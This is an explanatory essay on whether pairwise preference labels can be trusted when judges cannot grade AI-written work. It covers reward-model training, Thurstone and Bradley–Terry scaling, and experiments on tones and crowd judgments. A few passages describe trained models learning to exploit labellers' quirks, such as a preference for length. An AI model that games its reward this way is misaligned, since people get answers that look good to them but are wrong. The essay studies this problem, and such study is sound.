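# How far pairwise comparisons can be trusted when evaluators cannot grade the work

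## Grading, comparing and the labels used to train AI

Pairwise comparison is a way to measure qualities that cannot be measured directly. A judge looks at two items and picks the one that has more of the quality, and enough of these choices produce a ranking. Psychologists have used the method for about a century to study perception and attitudes. AI developers use it to train chatbots, on the assumption that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not grade either one. This assumption is plausible for songs or jokes, but it is less clear whether it holds when the judge does not understand the work.

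Suppose a person asks a chatbot a mathematics question well beyond their own training. The chatbot gives two answers, each several pages long, that reach opposite conclusions, and asks which one the person prefers. Both look tidy, and one is 50% longer than the other. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen describes how frustrating this is, because someone who knew the right answer would not have asked. The person can still choose one, and the company can use that choice to rank its models or train the next one.

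Experts now face cases like this too. Sites that collect unsolved mathematics problems hold dozens of AI-written proofs. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that for a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to check the argument, and some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to. A computer can sometimes check work that people cannot follow. It did so for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) calls almost unreadable, but a legal argument or a research plan cannot be checked this way.

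### Absolute and comparative judgment

An absolute judgment gives one item a grade, score or verdict on its own. A comparative judgment picks the better of two items without grading either. A judge is any human or AI that makes either kind of judgment.

First Proof, a project that sets AI systems research-level mathematics problems with unpublished solutions, relies on absolute judgment. For its June 2026 round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruited 30 specialist referees to put each AI-written proof into one of four categories, from essentially flawless to reject. A referee has to know what counts as a complete proof in the field and then establish that this one qualifies. Even specialists may be unable to establish this. The grading instructions in *RMA* (2026), a paper on AI agents for research mathematics, let experts mark a proof as inconclusive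 when they cannot establish a specialised claim with reasonable confidence.

Comparing two pieces of work demands less of an evaluator than grading them, because the evaluator need not know where the pass mark lies or remember how strictly they marked yesterday. But a comparison doesn't show how good either piece is in absolute terms, since the better of two proofs may still be wrong. For this reason, when Meta's researchers collected safety judgments for a chat model, they had annotators (judges who label AI outputs for training or testing) choose the better of two responses and separately record which of the two were safe (*Llama 2*, 2023). In 35% of the pairs neither response was safe, even though the annotators had chosen one as better.

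### From a choice to a training signal

Meta described its procedure in more detail than most companies do, and much of the later work follows the same sequence. An annotator writes a prompt, and two variants of the chat model answer it. Following written guidelines, the annotator chooses one answer and marks how much better it is on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". A record that a judge preferred one AI output to another is called a preference label. Meta gathered more than a million of these labels.

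Next the developers build a reward model, which they train on preference labels to predict which output judges would prefer. Meta started from a copy of its chat model and replaced the component that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusted this copy so that the chosen response in each pair tended to score higher than the rejected one, with a wider gap where annotators had marked a bigger difference. The rule that connects scores to choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise choices into one score per item. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), developers have widely assumed, often without noticing, that real annotators choose the way this formula requires.

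Once the reward model is trained, the chat model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In a version Meta used, the chat model produces several answers to the same prompt, and the developers train it further on the one that scored highest. No person needs to read any of these answers. The developers then repeat the cycle with fresh labels on the newest model's outputs, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on kinds of text missing from its training data.

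Annotators only compare responses, but the reward model trained on their comparisons scores each response on its own. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes the model as an intermediary that can be used at will to score any output after learning from a comparatively small amount of human feedback. If the annotators were responding to something other than quality, the model's scores will repeat their mistake across many responses that no annotator ever saw.

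Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs. The labels are the same, so any doubts about them remain.

### Why developers chose comparisons

The modern version of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and asked which clip was better. Most of these people were contractors who had read only a sentence or two describing the task. The researchers wanted to train systems on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. One of their examples is a simulated robot's backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to write a scoring program for or perform with a joystick.

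They asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Meta did so mainly because a simple choice between two responses let the company collect a wider variety of prompts. But Meta's researchers also came to think that comparison had a deeper advantage over paying people to write good answers and training the model to imitate them. Writers differ a great deal in skill, they argue, and a model that imitates them cannot do better than the best of them. They think comparison removes this limit because people can give useful feedback on writing better than their own, just as people who are not accomplished artists can still appreciate and criticise art.

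Huyen goes further and suggests that once models outperform people, judges may find it impossible to give a response a concrete score. They might still detect a difference between two responses, so comparison could be the only option left.

The analogy with art does not fully extend to evaluators who cannot grade the work, because it concerns judges who cannot produce it. Someone who cannot paint still sees the whole painting, and a contractor who has never done a backflip can see whether the robot landed on its feet. But one mathematical answer may be better than another because of a single valid step on the fourth page, which this kind of evaluator cannot tell from an invalid one. Huyen grants part of this, adding that many questions call for correctness and not preference. If a chatbot offers "yes" and "no" as answers to whether mobile phone radiation is linked to brain tumours, and users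 vote, the votes can train the model in the wrong direction.

The answers a form allows also matter. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them, and left the incomparable pairs out of the training data. Meta's annotators had to pick one of the two options, and "unsure" shared the lowest step of the scale with "negligibly better". When evaluators cannot judge the work, a form that requires a choice records their guesses as preferences.

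### Reliability and validity

The advantage that Christiano and colleagues had in mind, consistency, is a matter of reliability, which is how far judgments would come out the same if the same judges repeated them or other judges made them. Validity is how far judgments track the quality that someone wants to measure. Judges can agree and still be wrong. People often confuse reliability with validity, but this does little harm in ordinary life, because judges who agree are often right.

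Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of long technical answers, with exactly one correct answer in each pair. Ten annotators label every pair. None of them can follow the reasoning, and each independently prefers the longer answer. They agree on all 100 pairs and make the same choices when asked again a month later, so their labels are perfectly reliable. But if the longer answer is correct in 50 of the pairs, the annotators are right 50 times, which is no better than chance. If the models tend to pad their mistakes, so that the longer answer is correct in only 30 pairs, the annotators are right 30 times, and the developer would get more correct labels by reversing them all.

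Hiring more annotators of the same kind would not help, because collecting more labels tends to average out random errors but not a preference that all the annotators share. The usual test of a reward model would not detect this shared preference either. Meta, for instance, held back some labels from each batch and checked how often its reward models predicted them. A reward model that simply gave longer answers higher scores would predict every label in the example, and training against it would produce a chatbot that writes longer answers.

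Length in this example is a surface feature, a visible property that can sway a judge whether or not it reflects quality. Other surface features include polish, confident wording and neat formatting.

Developers often report agreement between evaluators because it is the easiest thing to measure. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, assessed its labels by having people and AI models judge the same pairs and counting how often their choices matched. This is a sound check on reliability, but it doesn't show whether the matching choices were good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of preference training to text, warns that when the same labellers train a model and then evaluate it, a good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy them, not that their judgments capture what people really care about. Training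 also gives the model an incentive to exploit quirks in how they label.

The validity of labels depends on what they are for. If a company wants to know which answers its users enjoy, a liking for long answers is part of the finding rather than an error. Some instructions are so open that it is hard to say what an error would be. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* quotes Anthropic as saying it had largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" mean. But for a proof or a drug dosage, which answer is better depends on the facts, whatever the judges like.

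### What the judge can perceive

Whether a comparison can be trusted therefore depends on what the judge is responding to. Two AI-written proofs of the same theorem can illustrate three different situations.

**The judge can grade.** A specialist in the field reads both proofs and could grade each one. Comparing them may be quicker or more consistent, but the specialist could always grade them instead, and could use the grades to check the comparisons.

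**The judge cannot grade but perceives some real difference.** A mathematician from a neighbouring field might be unable to certify either of two proofs, but notice that one applies a theorem to a case the theorem does not cover. Their preference for the other proof is informative, even though they could not have turned what they noticed into a grade. The hope that comparison will keep working on AI systems that outperform people depends on this situation being common. The preferred proof may still contain a fatal error.

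**The judge sees only surface features.** The person who asked the chatbot sees length, layout and tone. If these happen to correlate with quality, the person's choices will seem more reliable than they are until the correlation breaks down. That is a real concern with AI writing. Tao finds that AI-written proofs have nearly flawless spelling, grammar and formatting, but often dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the most interesting and novel parts. A reader who cannot tell which steps are trivial may well mistake the detail for thoroughness.

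All three judges leave the same record, a note that A beat B. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues for collecting labels from ordinary chatbot users, partly on the ground that they know their own subjects better than hired annotators do. That is plausible for a programmer who asks for code they could have written themselves. But Huyen's user, who asked because they did not know the answer, produces the same kind of label.

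The same person can also move between these situations from one pair to the next. A reader who would catch a proof that contradicts itself in the second line may have only the formatting to go on when the flaw is subtle. A general verdict that comparisons work or fail would therefore be of little use. The evidence has to show when judges can grade the work, when they can perceive only a difference, and when they are reacting to surface features. Agreement among judges cannot locate the boundary between the last two, because judges can agree on either side of it. To find it, researchers need pairs whose true order they already know from another source, such as a physical measurement or an answer key, and judges who have to choose without that source.

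## What measurement theory predicts

A judge who compares items A and B many times will sometimes reverse the choice. Psychologists use the frequency of these reversals to measure how far apart the two items seem to the judge. If the judge picks A nearly every time, A seems much better than B, and if the judge picks A 55 times out of 100, the two seem almost equal. Formulas built on this idea turn choices into scores. With one addition, they also show when a judge who barely understands the work is still likely to choose correctly.

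### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the observation that the same handwriting specimen looks a little better on one occasion and a little worse on another. Thurstone defined a scale on which these changing impressions form a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The centre of the curve is the specimen's scale value. When two specimens appear together, the judge picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. The full law is

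S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two specimens, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions they make. The correlation r measures how closely the two impressions rise and fall together. x₁₂ is the share of times the judge chose specimen 1, converted into standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 76% gives about 0.71 and 84% gives about 1.

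In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, both impressions vary equally and independently. If their common standard deviation is the unit of measurement, the law shrinks to

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

The number 1.4142 is √2, and it appears because both impressions fluctuate and their variances add. A judge who prefers the first specimen 76 times out of 100 therefore places it 1.4142 × 0.71, or about one unit, above the second. The same equation also runs the other way, from scale values to choices:

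P(1 beats 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √2)

P is the probability that the judge picks specimen 1, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean.

The scale has no natural zero, so Thurstone picked one specimen as the origin. The scale measures perceived excellence, and the formula has no term for how good the handwriting actually is. If every judge admires slanted letters, slanted specimens get higher scale values even if they are no better.

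Thurstone saw part of this difficulty. The law describes one observer who judges the same pairs repeatedly, and applying it to a group also requires the group's impressions to be normally distributed. Thurstone thought this was a safe assumption unless the group was split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen", which can produce a distribution with two peaks. But a prejudice that everyone shares shifts all the impressions in the same direction without changing the shape of the distribution, so the law fits the choices as well as it would without the prejudice.

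### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and developers now use it to train reward models. It gives each item i a single score, wᵢ, and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵢ − wⱼ))

where e is the constant 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat this model and Thurstone's Case V as members of one family. In both, the probability depends only on the difference between two scores, measured against the noise in the judgments, and the models differ only in the curve that turns this difference into a probability.

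A computer finds the scores by searching for the set that makes the recorded choices most probable. Judges don't have to compare every pair. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 85%. Judges' choices can differ from these predictions, and neither model fits a circular pattern in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

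The choice of pairs affects how accurate the scores are. Shah and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of comparisons, squared error grows with the square of the number of items if every item is compared with every other. If the items are compared only in a chain, A with B, B with C and so on, the worst-case error grows at least with the cube. The models also require some disagreement among the comparisons. If an item wins every comparison, no finite score fits best, because a higher one would always fit slightly better.

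A good fit shows that one number per item accounts for the choices. It doesn't show that the number is quality.

### Separating quality from appearance

To see how seeming better and being better can come apart, suppose that a judge's impression of an item has four parts:

impression = k × quality + b × surface feature + severity + noise

The first number, k, is the judge's sensitivity to quality. At k = 1, one more unit of quality adds one unit to the impression, and at k = 0 the judge cannot perceive quality. The second, b, is how strongly a surface feature such as length affects the impression. Severity is the amount a judge adds to or subtracts from the impression of every item, positive for a lenient judge and negative for a harsh one. Noise changes unpredictably from one reading to the next.

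When one judge compares two items, the difference between the impressions is

k × quality gap + b × surface gap + difference in noise

The judge's severity cancels out of the comparison because it shifts both impressions by the same amount. Thurstone describes the same effect in a judge whose "mood slightly more generous and tolerant than ordinarily" raises the apparent excellence of both specimens. The surface term cancels only if the two items are equal on the surface feature, such as two answers of the same length.

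Now suppose that the noise in each impression has a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the judge picks the better item is then

P(right) = Φ((k × quality gap − b × opposing surface gap) / √2)

The opposing surface gap is how far the worse item leads on the surface feature. If the better item leads, the gap is negative and the surface feature helps the judge.

### The model in numbers

Suppose severity also has a standard deviation of 1 across judges, and the better item is one unit higher in quality. A judge with k = 1 and b = 0 who compares the two items is right 76% of the time. If two separate graders score one item each, the better item gets the higher score only 69% of the time, because one grader may be harsher than the other. Matching the single comparison would take two graders per item, or four grades in all.

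Thurstone's full formula gives the same two figures. Each impression has a variance of 2, half from noise and half from severity. With one judge, both impressions share the same severity, so their correlation r is ½ and the standard deviation of their difference is √2. With two unrelated graders, r is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.

But one grader who scored both items would also order them correctly 76% of the time, as long as their severity stayed the same. So in this model, comparison helps only because the same judge sees both items under the same conditions.

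Suppose next that the judges can barely perceive quality, with k = 0.2 and b still 0. One comparison is right only 56% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 judges is right about 87% of the time if the judges are independent, meaning that the noise in one judge's impressions is unrelated to the noise in another's. This is the best case for collecting comparisons from people who could not grade the work, because their errors mostly cancel.

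The result changes if judges also respond to a surface feature. If the worse item leads by one unit on that feature and b = 0.5, its 0.5 advantage in appearance outweighs the better item's 0.2 advantage in quality, so one judge is right 42% of the time and the majority about 4%. With b = 2, each judge is right only 10% of the time, but two judges agree 82% of the time.

| Sensitivity (k) | Surface pull (b) | One comparison right | Majority of 101 right | Two comparing judges agree | Scores from two separate graders right |
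|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76% | over 99% | 64% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 56% | 87% | 51% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 42% | 4% | 51% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 10% | under 1% | 82% | 18% |

When k is 0.2, two judges agree about 51% of the time both when b is 0 and when b is 0.5, but the majority is usually right in one case and almost always wrong in the other. In the table, the judges who agree most often are also wrong most often.

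The last column shows that comparison can also make the ordering less accurate. When b is 2, separate graders put the items in the right order 18% of the time, against 10% for a comparing judge. This happens because differences in severity between graders can offset the mistake they share, and comparison removes those differences but not the mistake.

Comparisons therefore help only while

k × quality gap > b × opposing surface gap

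With a weight of k = 0.2 on quality, a weight of b = 0.5 on the surface feature and a quality gap of 1, judges tend to prefer the worse item if it leads by more than 0.4 units on the surface feature. Adding independent judges moves the majority's accuracy towards 100% if the lead is below 0.4 and towards zero if it is above.

Surface features sometimes help a judge pick the better item. If the better item leads by one unit on the surface feature, a judge with b = 0.5 is right 69% of the time, compared with 56% for a judge who ignores appearance. A developer who tested annotators on such pairs would conclude that those swayed by appearance were better, but their accuracy would fall to 42% if the worse answers were the longer ones.

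Suppose instead that the surface feature favours the better item in half the pairs and the worse item in the other half. One judge is right 55% of the time on average. A majority vote of 101 judges gets nearly all the first half right and nearly all the second half wrong, for an average of 52%. The extra hundred labels per pair don't improve accuracy, whereas without the feature's influence they would have raised it from 56% to 87%. Length is the obvious candidate for such a feature, and researchers have measured how much it sways people who read AI answers.

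The model simplifies real judging by treating quality as one number and giving every judge the same k and b. In practice, k can change from pair to pair, even for one judge. The condition has to hold for the pair being compared, so a good average score on easy pairs is weak evidence that it holds for hard ones.

### Choosing between two items or judging one

Signal detection theory, a theory of decisions made from noisy evidence, gives another reason to expect comparisons to do well. In a yes/no task, an observer hears one sound and says whether it contains a faint tone. In a two-choice task, the observer hears one sound with the tone and one without, and says which had it. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions the two kinds of sound make, in standard deviations of noise. An unbiased observer should be right with probability Φ(d′/2) in the yes/no task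 and Φ(d′/√2) in the two-choice task.

At a d′ of 1, these formulas give 69% for yes/no and 76% for two-choice. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* also equates a d′ of 1 with about 76% correct when the observer has no preference between the two intervals. *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition* (Langley, 2006) reports that experiments on detecting a stimulus confirm the predicted advantage of √2, but that the prediction sometimes fails when people have to tell two stimuli apart. Comparing two pieces of work looks more like telling two stimuli apart.

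The two tasks also give observers unequal amounts of information. UNSW's *Alternative designs*, a guide to perception experiments, points out that a yes/no trial presents one stimulus and a two-choice trial presents two. If the yes/no observer got two independent looks at the same stimulus and averaged them, the noise would shrink by a factor of √2 and accuracy would rise to 76%, the same as in the two-choice task. So the theory doesn't imply that people see quality more clearly when they compare.

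Two-choice tasks do spare the judge from setting a threshold. In a yes/no task, the observer has to decide how strong an impression must be to count as a "yes", and a lenient observer may say yes to nearly everything. A judge choosing between two items can still favour whichever comes first, but researchers can reduce the effect on accuracy by randomising the order. Suppose a judge with k = 1 and b = 0 adds 0.5 to the impression of the first item. This judge is right 86% of the time when the better item comes first and 64% when it comes second. With random ordering, average accuracy is 75%, only one point lower than with no bias. Researchers cannot randomise length in the same way, because it is part of the answer.

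The experimenter also guarantees that one of the two stimuli contains the signal, but two AI-written proofs may both be invalid.

### Measuring the noise in scores and comparisons

In the impression model, one person who scores two items does as well as one person who compares them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether real people do too, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. They ran seven experiments with 100 workers in each. Some workers, chosen at random, gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The others saw items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number.

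To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers turned the scores into choices. For each pair of consecutive items, they treated the one a worker had scored higher as that worker's choice, and they counted a tie as half an error. Since the same worker had scored both items, a constant severity would cancel here too, so it could not explain any remaining advantage for comparison.

The revised figures, which Shah and colleagues also published in a journal in 2016, were:

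| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Numbers of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
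| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparison produced fewer errors in all five tasks with known answers, and it was faster in all seven. The other two tasks, taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other, which measures only reliability.

The advantage varied widely and was largest for circles and piano notes, where people can see or hear the difference directly. For spelling mistakes, it was two percentage points. People comparing two paragraphs still had to find the mistakes in each, and they were wrong 40% of the time.

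The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain, because several changed between versions of the paper. Shah and colleagues reported a scoring error of 46% for city distances in 2014, but later reported 20%. The results for taglines changed from slightly favouring comparison to slightly favouring scoring. Both versions still favour comparison in every task with a known answer.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by privately scoring each and subtracting, and that a direct comparison often has less noise than one derived from scores. Scores would contain everything a comparison does, and more, only if people did compare that way.

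Less noise is not automatically enough, since a comparison records only which item won and a score also records by how much. To weigh the two, Shah and colleagues asked how well the best possible method could recover the true values in the worst case. Suppose there are d items and n judgments spread evenly over them. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in comparisons and σc that of the noise in scores. Under models with normally distributed noise and enough judgments, the expected squared error from scores is

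σc² × d/n

and the error from comparisons lies between

L × σ² × d/n and U × σ² × d/n

The multipliers L and U depend on σ and on the range allowed for the true values, but not on n or d. Comparing is therefore sure to be better when U × σ² < σc², and scoring when L × σ² > σc². Because d/n appears in every expression, collecting more judgments improves both methods at the same rate and doesn't change which one is better.

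The proof doesn't establish which method wins between the two conditions, and this range is wide. With the constants in the 2014 version, U is never below 80, so comparison is guaranteed to win only if scores have at least 80 times the noise variance of comparisons. *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee and Courtade, 2021) raised the lower limit on the error from comparisons, which extends the range where scoring is known to win. The proof is more useful for showing that the noise per judgment determines which method wins than for providing a practical cut-off.

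Shah and colleagues also pooled answers from five workers at a time on three of the tasks. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better than scores did on all three. They recovered the actual values better for city distances and piano notes, but slightly worse for spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced the noise least. The ordering result for city distances looks doubtful, because the ranking from scores had almost no correlation with the true order (0.085, where 1 is a perfect match) even though the scoring error was only 20%. The 2014 version of the paper reported the same correlation but put that error at 46%.

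In 2014 Shah and colleagues sensibly concluded from this that one should collect a few judgments of each kind on items whose answers are known, measure the noise, and then choose a method. A developer whose annotators cannot grade the work may have no such items. Agreement between annotators is no substitute, because a shared preference for length would look like low noise. The proof also has no term for surface features such as length, since it assumes that only noise separates the judges' answers from the true values.

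### What badly calibrated scores still contain

Scores from different people can provide useful information beyond the order they imply, even if nobody knows anything about how each person uses the scale. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. Their result contradicts a common argument for comparison, which holds that only the order is useful because one person's 7 may be another's 4.

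Wang and Shah's basic case has two items and two reviewers, who are randomly assigned one item each to score. No reviewer has seen both items, so there are no rankings, and someone restricted to rankings can only guess which item is better. Choosing the item with the higher score doesn't reliably help. If one reviewer always scores above the other, the higher score always comes from that reviewer, who gets the better item half the time. They prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing in every possible case.

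A rule with some randomness does. It picks the higher-scoring item with probability

(1 + w(gap)) / 2

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and w is any function that starts at or above 0 and rises with the gap but stays below 1, such as gap/(1 + gap). The larger the gap, the more the rule trusts the higher score.

Suppose two items have true values of 0.8 and 0.3. One reviewer reports values exactly, and the other adds 1 to everything. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. The gap is 1.5, and the rule picks the better item with probability 80%. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 1.3 and 0.8. The worse item now scores higher, but the gap is only 0.5, so the rule still picks the better item 33% of the time. The average is 57%. The rule works because leniency and quality add up when they favour the same item and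 partly cancel when they don't, so the gap is smaller when it is misleading.

The same idea extends to longer rankings. Wang and Shah show that a method using reviewers' scores recovers the full ranking more often than any method using only their comparisons, when each reviewer scores a pair of items and every true order is equally likely. So asking only for comparisons loses information, even when nobody can calibrate the scores.

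The gain can be very small, though, and the rule gives up accuracy when reviewers are well calibrated. In a simulation of the two-item case, one setting of the rule removed about 9% of the errors expected from guessing when one reviewer was biased. With two perfectly calibrated reviewers, it removed about 25%, while trusting the higher score would have removed all of them. Wang and Shah also limit their argument to careful work such as peer review. They note that in quick online tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and comparing is often easier and faster than scoring. The crowd experiments used such tasks, so the two sets of results are compatible.

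For evaluators who cannot grade the work, the more important limit is Wang and Shah's assumption that every reviewer's score rises with the item's true value. Reviewers in their model can still be harsh, lenient or erratic in how they space their scores. Their extension to noisy scores allows random error, but not a preference for the wrong feature. A reader who rewards length breaks the assumption whenever the longer of two proofs is the wrong one, and asking that reader for scores as well as choices would not correct the ranking.

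## Laboratory experiments on tones, lines and other stimuli

Tones and lines make good test material because the experimenter knows the right answer exactly, such as which of two tones is higher. Psychologists have used such material for more than a century to study how well people label things one at a time. Advocates of comparison often cite the results as evidence that people compare better than they grade.

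The standard experiment is called absolute identification. The experimenter tells the participant that a set contains, say, ten tones, numbered from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest, then plays them one at a time in random order. After each tone the participant gives its number, and usually learns the correct answer before hearing the next. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller drew attention to how badly people do at this task. Stewart, Brown and Chater explain in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005) that people who can easily tell any two neighbouring tones apart still cannot reliably identify more than a handful of them.

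### How many tones people can name

In an experiment Pollack published in 1952, listeners named tones spread between 100 and 8,000 Hz. They made no mistakes with two, three or four tones, but errors appeared at five and increased as the set grew to 14. Laming estimates in *Relativity in Human Judgment* (2025) that the same range contains about 2,000 just noticeable steps, each wide enough that a listener can tell two tones apart 75% of the time when hearing them close together.

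Psychologists express the limit on naming in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, two bits cover four options and three bits cover eight, so a limit of b bits is equivalent to naming 2ᵇ categories without error. Perfect naming of ten tones would take 3.3 bits. Stewart and colleagues collected the limits that earlier experimenters had measured, including these:

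| What people had to name | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1.9 to 2.2 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Frequency of a tone | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3.0 to 4.9 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5.3 to 8.0 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 8.6 to 11.3 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.2 to 3.9 | 9.2 to 14.9 |

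When a listener with a limit of 2.3 bits misnames one of the ten tones, the answer is usually only one or two numbers away from the right one. The limit is equivalent to sorting tones perfectly into about five categories, but the listener does not actually name five of the ten tones perfectly and guess the rest.

Poor hearing cannot explain the limit on how many tones people can name, because spacing the tones further apart barely helps. In one experiment that Stewart and colleagues review, doubling the range of frequencies had almost no effect on accuracy. That result is hard to explain with models built on Thurstone's idea of a fixed amount of noise in each impression, since wider spacing should then make every tone easier to name. In another experiment, people could tell stimuli 5 and 6 apart almost perfectly when the set contained only those two, but confused them when the set was larger.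 Stewart and colleagues conclude that the difficulty arises when people turn an impression into a label. People can choose the higher of two tones without labelling either one.

Listeners can detect much smaller differences by comparing tones than by naming them, but a comparison can carry less information than a label. A choice between two tones can transmit at most one bit, whereas naming a single tone can transmit more than two bits. Putting ten tones in order by comparison alone can take 22 comparisons, even if the listener never makes a mistake.

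Practice and reference points can raise the limit on naming. *Multidimensional Scaling Methods for Absolute Identification Data* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2010) reports that after about ten hours of practice, 22 of 58 participants could name more than nine stimuli, and the best result was equivalent to naming 17.5. People reading a pointer between two marks can name about ten positions, which Laming attributes to the marks. Pollack also played listeners a reference tone and told them which one it was. When the same tone came next, their accuracy was equivalent to naming 10.6 tones, but the improvement did not extend to neighbouring tones. A grader with practice and good reference examples may therefore do much better than the table suggests.

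### How earlier stimuli affect a label

People name the highest and lowest stimuli in a set more accurately than those in the middle. This edge effect occurs partly because errors at the ends can go in only one direction. For example, a listener can mistake the lowest tone only for a higher one.

The label people give a stimulus also depends on the stimuli before it. They respond as if the current stimulus were closer to the previous one than it is, so a medium tone gets a higher number after a high tone than after a low one. Stimuli from two or more trials back push the response away from themselves, but this effect is weaker and fades over about five trials. Stewart and colleagues know of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of earlier trials. In one study, people guessed the numbers without any stimuli, and their guesses still moved towards the number they had just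 been told was correct.

These effects weaken the impression model's assumption that a judge's severity stays fixed from one item to the next, because a listener's severity changes with the tones just heard. Two grades from one person may therefore not be on quite the same scale, even when given a minute apart. Teachers marking a long run of scripts face a similar problem.

### The relative judgment model

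Laming explains the results by arguing that all judgments are comparisons and that absolute judgment does not exist. On this view, someone who labels a single tone is comparing it with the tone before. In an earlier version of the theory, from 1984, Laming proposed that people can make only about five distinctions in such a comparison: much less, less, equal, more and much more.

Stewart and colleagues developed the idea into a relative judgment model, which assumes that people don't use any lasting memory of how each tone sounds. The model produces a label in four steps.

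1. The listener perceives the difference between the current tone and the previous one. The model measures it as the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, so equal ratios count as equal differences.
2. Traces of earlier differences contaminate this one, and recent differences do so more than older ones.
3. The listener converts the result into a number of steps on the response scale and adds it to the correct answer from the previous trial. If the last tone was number 4 and this one seems three steps higher, the answer is 7.
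4. Noise enters as the listener settles on a label, and its effect grows with the number of labels still possible. If the last tone was 4 and this one is higher, six labels remain (5 to 10). If the last tone was 6, only four remain.

The second step accounts for both the pull and the push. Suppose that only the most recent earlier difference interferes, with a weight of α, and that the listener judges the size of a step correctly. Before noise, the response is then

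response = current + α × (previous − the one before that)

The previous stimulus has a positive weight, so the response shifts towards it, and the one before that has a negative weight, so the response shifts away from it. If α is 0.2 and the tones are 8, 4 and then 7, the response to the last tone is 7 + 0.2 × (4 − 8), or 6.2, and the listener will probably say 6. The fourth step helps explain the edge effect, because on average fewer labels remain possible when the current tone is near an end of the range.

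To test the model, Stewart and colleagues had 120 students name tones from sets of six, eight or ten. Depending on the set, the students transmitted between 1.26 and 1.52 bits on average, equivalent to naming fewer than three tones without error. Yet only 1.2% of their responses implied the wrong direction of change from the previous tone, so they nearly always knew whether the pitch had gone up or down, even when they could not name the tone.

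An experiment with two kinds of sound further supports the model. Participants identified which of eight loudness levels each sound had, and the experimenters randomly played each sound as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed between trials, the previous sound influenced the response less, and accuracy fell. This is what one would expect if people needed the previous sound for comparison. If the previous sound merely biased an absolute judgment, accuracy should have risen.

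### Objections to the model

When tone 1 comes before tone 10, the model predicts large noise and poor accuracy, because nine labels remain possible. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, showed that people do not have this difficulty after large jumps. They found settings that let the model fit their data better, but it then mispredicted how easily people confuse neighbouring stimuli. They concluded that matching the averages made the model's detailed predictions wrong.

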